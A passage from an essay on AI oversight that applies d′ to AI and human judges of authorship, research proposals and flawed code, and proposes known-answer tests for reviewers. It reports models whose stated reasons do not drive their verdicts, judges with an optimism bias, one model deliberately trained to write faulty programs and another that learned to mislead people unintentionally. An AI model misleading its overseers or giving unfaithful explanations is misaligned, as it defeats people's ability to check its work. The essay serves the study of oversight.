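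Fine-tuning may have improved judgments of truth and harmed judgments of authorship because the training data included examples of only the first task. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The experiment that added labelled news articles to a model's training also suggests that examples determine whether a model's answers are right or reversed.

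Overseers can't necessarily avoid reversed judgments by reading a model's activations instead of its answers. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, the probes also ordered the texts backwards, with a median d′ of −0.46 for the Gemma models. A probe learns which features are associated with AI authorship in one set of texts, but the same features can be associated with human authorship in another.

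### Frontier models that recognise authors

Laubrock's models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and much stronger models no longer get authorship backwards. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models by giving them one document at a time, with no web access or examples, and asking who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. This gives a d′ of about 5.6, but the estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single false alarm.

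AI models' accuracy at telling whether a person or an AI had written the prose rose only recently, from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Open-weight models still did worse, but even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest in the main comparison, had a d′ of about 2.3 at telling fully human documents from fully AI ones.

Desai and colleagues' experiment differed from Laubrock's in more than model size. Their documents averaged 751 words, while Laubrock cut the chat messages to 25 words. They also had the models list their evidence before giving a verdict, whereas Laubrock measured an immediate preference between two words. For documents in which an AI had put a person's ideas into words, listing the evidence first raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy about the ideas by more than ten percentage points. The newest models may therefore have better information, use it better, or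 both.

Even a very good judge can cite a misleading cue. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a document must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it made that argument about texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy about the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Yet when every year in 190 dated documents was changed to 2026, each of the three leading models tested changed at most four verdicts, no more than when it was asked the same question twice. The reason a model gives may not be what determined its verdict, so reading its explanation is a poor way to check its judgment.

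These results show that AI judges can avoid the authorship reversal, but not that the same models can tell good work from bad, which an overseer must be able to do.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on a task closer to oversight. The judge sees two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

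The team estimated that other experts would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. The formula for paired tests converts 77% to a d′ of 1.04, 60% to 0.36 and 41% to −0.32.

But 92 pairs are too few to establish a small reversal. If the pairs were independent, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. If 19 models guessed independently, the lowest score would average around 40%.

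The pairs are also not independent, because they reuse the same 50 proposals, some of them up to ten times. A model that scores one highly rated proposal too low will get several pairs wrong. Suppose a model gives each proposal a random score, every proposal appears equally often, and the researchers consistently favour or reject each one. The results for two pairs that share a proposal then have a correlation of 1/3, which raises the standard error from 5.2 to about 8.7 percentage points. Guessing would usually produce a score between about 33% and 67%. A score would therefore have to be below about a third to suggest a true reversal, and by the same standard Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill.

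Baig and colleagues found a cue that could lower scores. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Because the team averaged over both orders, this effect alone would pull scores towards 50% rather than below it.

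Even a score of 20% would show only that a model disagrees with researchers. The researchers agreed with each other on just 53% of comparisons before discussion, and on 68% only when they were strongly confident after discussion. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two reviewers with independent errors would agree 68% of the time whether each was right 80% of the time or only 20% (.8² + .2² = .68).

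The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Related work gives no sign of a reversal. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions for *SoundnessBench* and used the original reviewers' soundness scores. According to a summary of the paper on Hugging Face, current models showed a persistent optimism bias, a leaning towards approval. In Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models proposed and ranked experiments. Their first choices matched the AI auditors' highest-valued experiment more often than a random pick would, though not demonstrably more often than taking the first one written.

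These 2026 studies test whether AI judges agree with experts or with AI auditors. None measures whether human reviewers accept flawed AI work more often than sound work, so the clearest evidence for that is still one condition of a 2024 experiment.

### Testing reviewers with known answers

Both sides of the argument could accept a direct test, in which an organisation mixes unmarked cases with known answers into its reviewers' usual work and records which ones they reject. The cases must include sound outputs as well as flawed ones.

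The organisation should also calculate d′ separately for each kind of error. For example, a hypothetical reviewer of AI-written programs sees 200 sound programs and 100 programs with each of three faults, and she rejects 20% of the sound ones.

| Fault | Rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on unusual input | 85% | 1.88 |
| Fails on large inputs | 30% | 0.32 |
| Solves the wrong problem, with a convincing explanation | 8% | −0.56 |
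| All three together | 41% | 0.61 |

Her overall d′ is well above zero, yet programs of the third kind look better to her than sound ones. Her d′ for that kind is −0.56, with a standard error of about 0.21, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 programs of each faulty kind, the standard error would be about 0.42, and the same result would be weak evidence of a reversal.

If d′ is low but positive, more time or more reviewers should help. If d′ is high but reviewers reject few flawed outputs, they need to be stricter. If d′ is negative for one kind of error, adding similar reviewers will make things worse, and the organisation should train reviewers to spot that error or use a different check, such as running the program on harder tests.

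The flawed cases should be mistakes that the system made in ordinary use, because planted mistakes may look quite different. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had detected faulty programs almost perfectly (an AUC of .993) in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The method did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

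A good test result also no longer applies once the AI system changes. In the question-answering experiment, evaluators' estimated d′ fell from 0.36 to −0.44 because the model changed, though their skills presumably stayed the same. Reviewers therefore need to be retested after each major update, and AI judges need the same test as people.

Known answers are easiest to get when slow, careful work can settle the question. Wen and colleagues used readers with no time limit to check the passages and an average of 34 tests to check each program. Research proposals are harder, because nobody knows at the time which ones will succeed. Reviewers could judge old proposals whose results are now known, but people tend to run only the experiments that looked promising. Kanke tried to avoid this problem by attempting all 415 proposed experiments, including those the models had ranked last.
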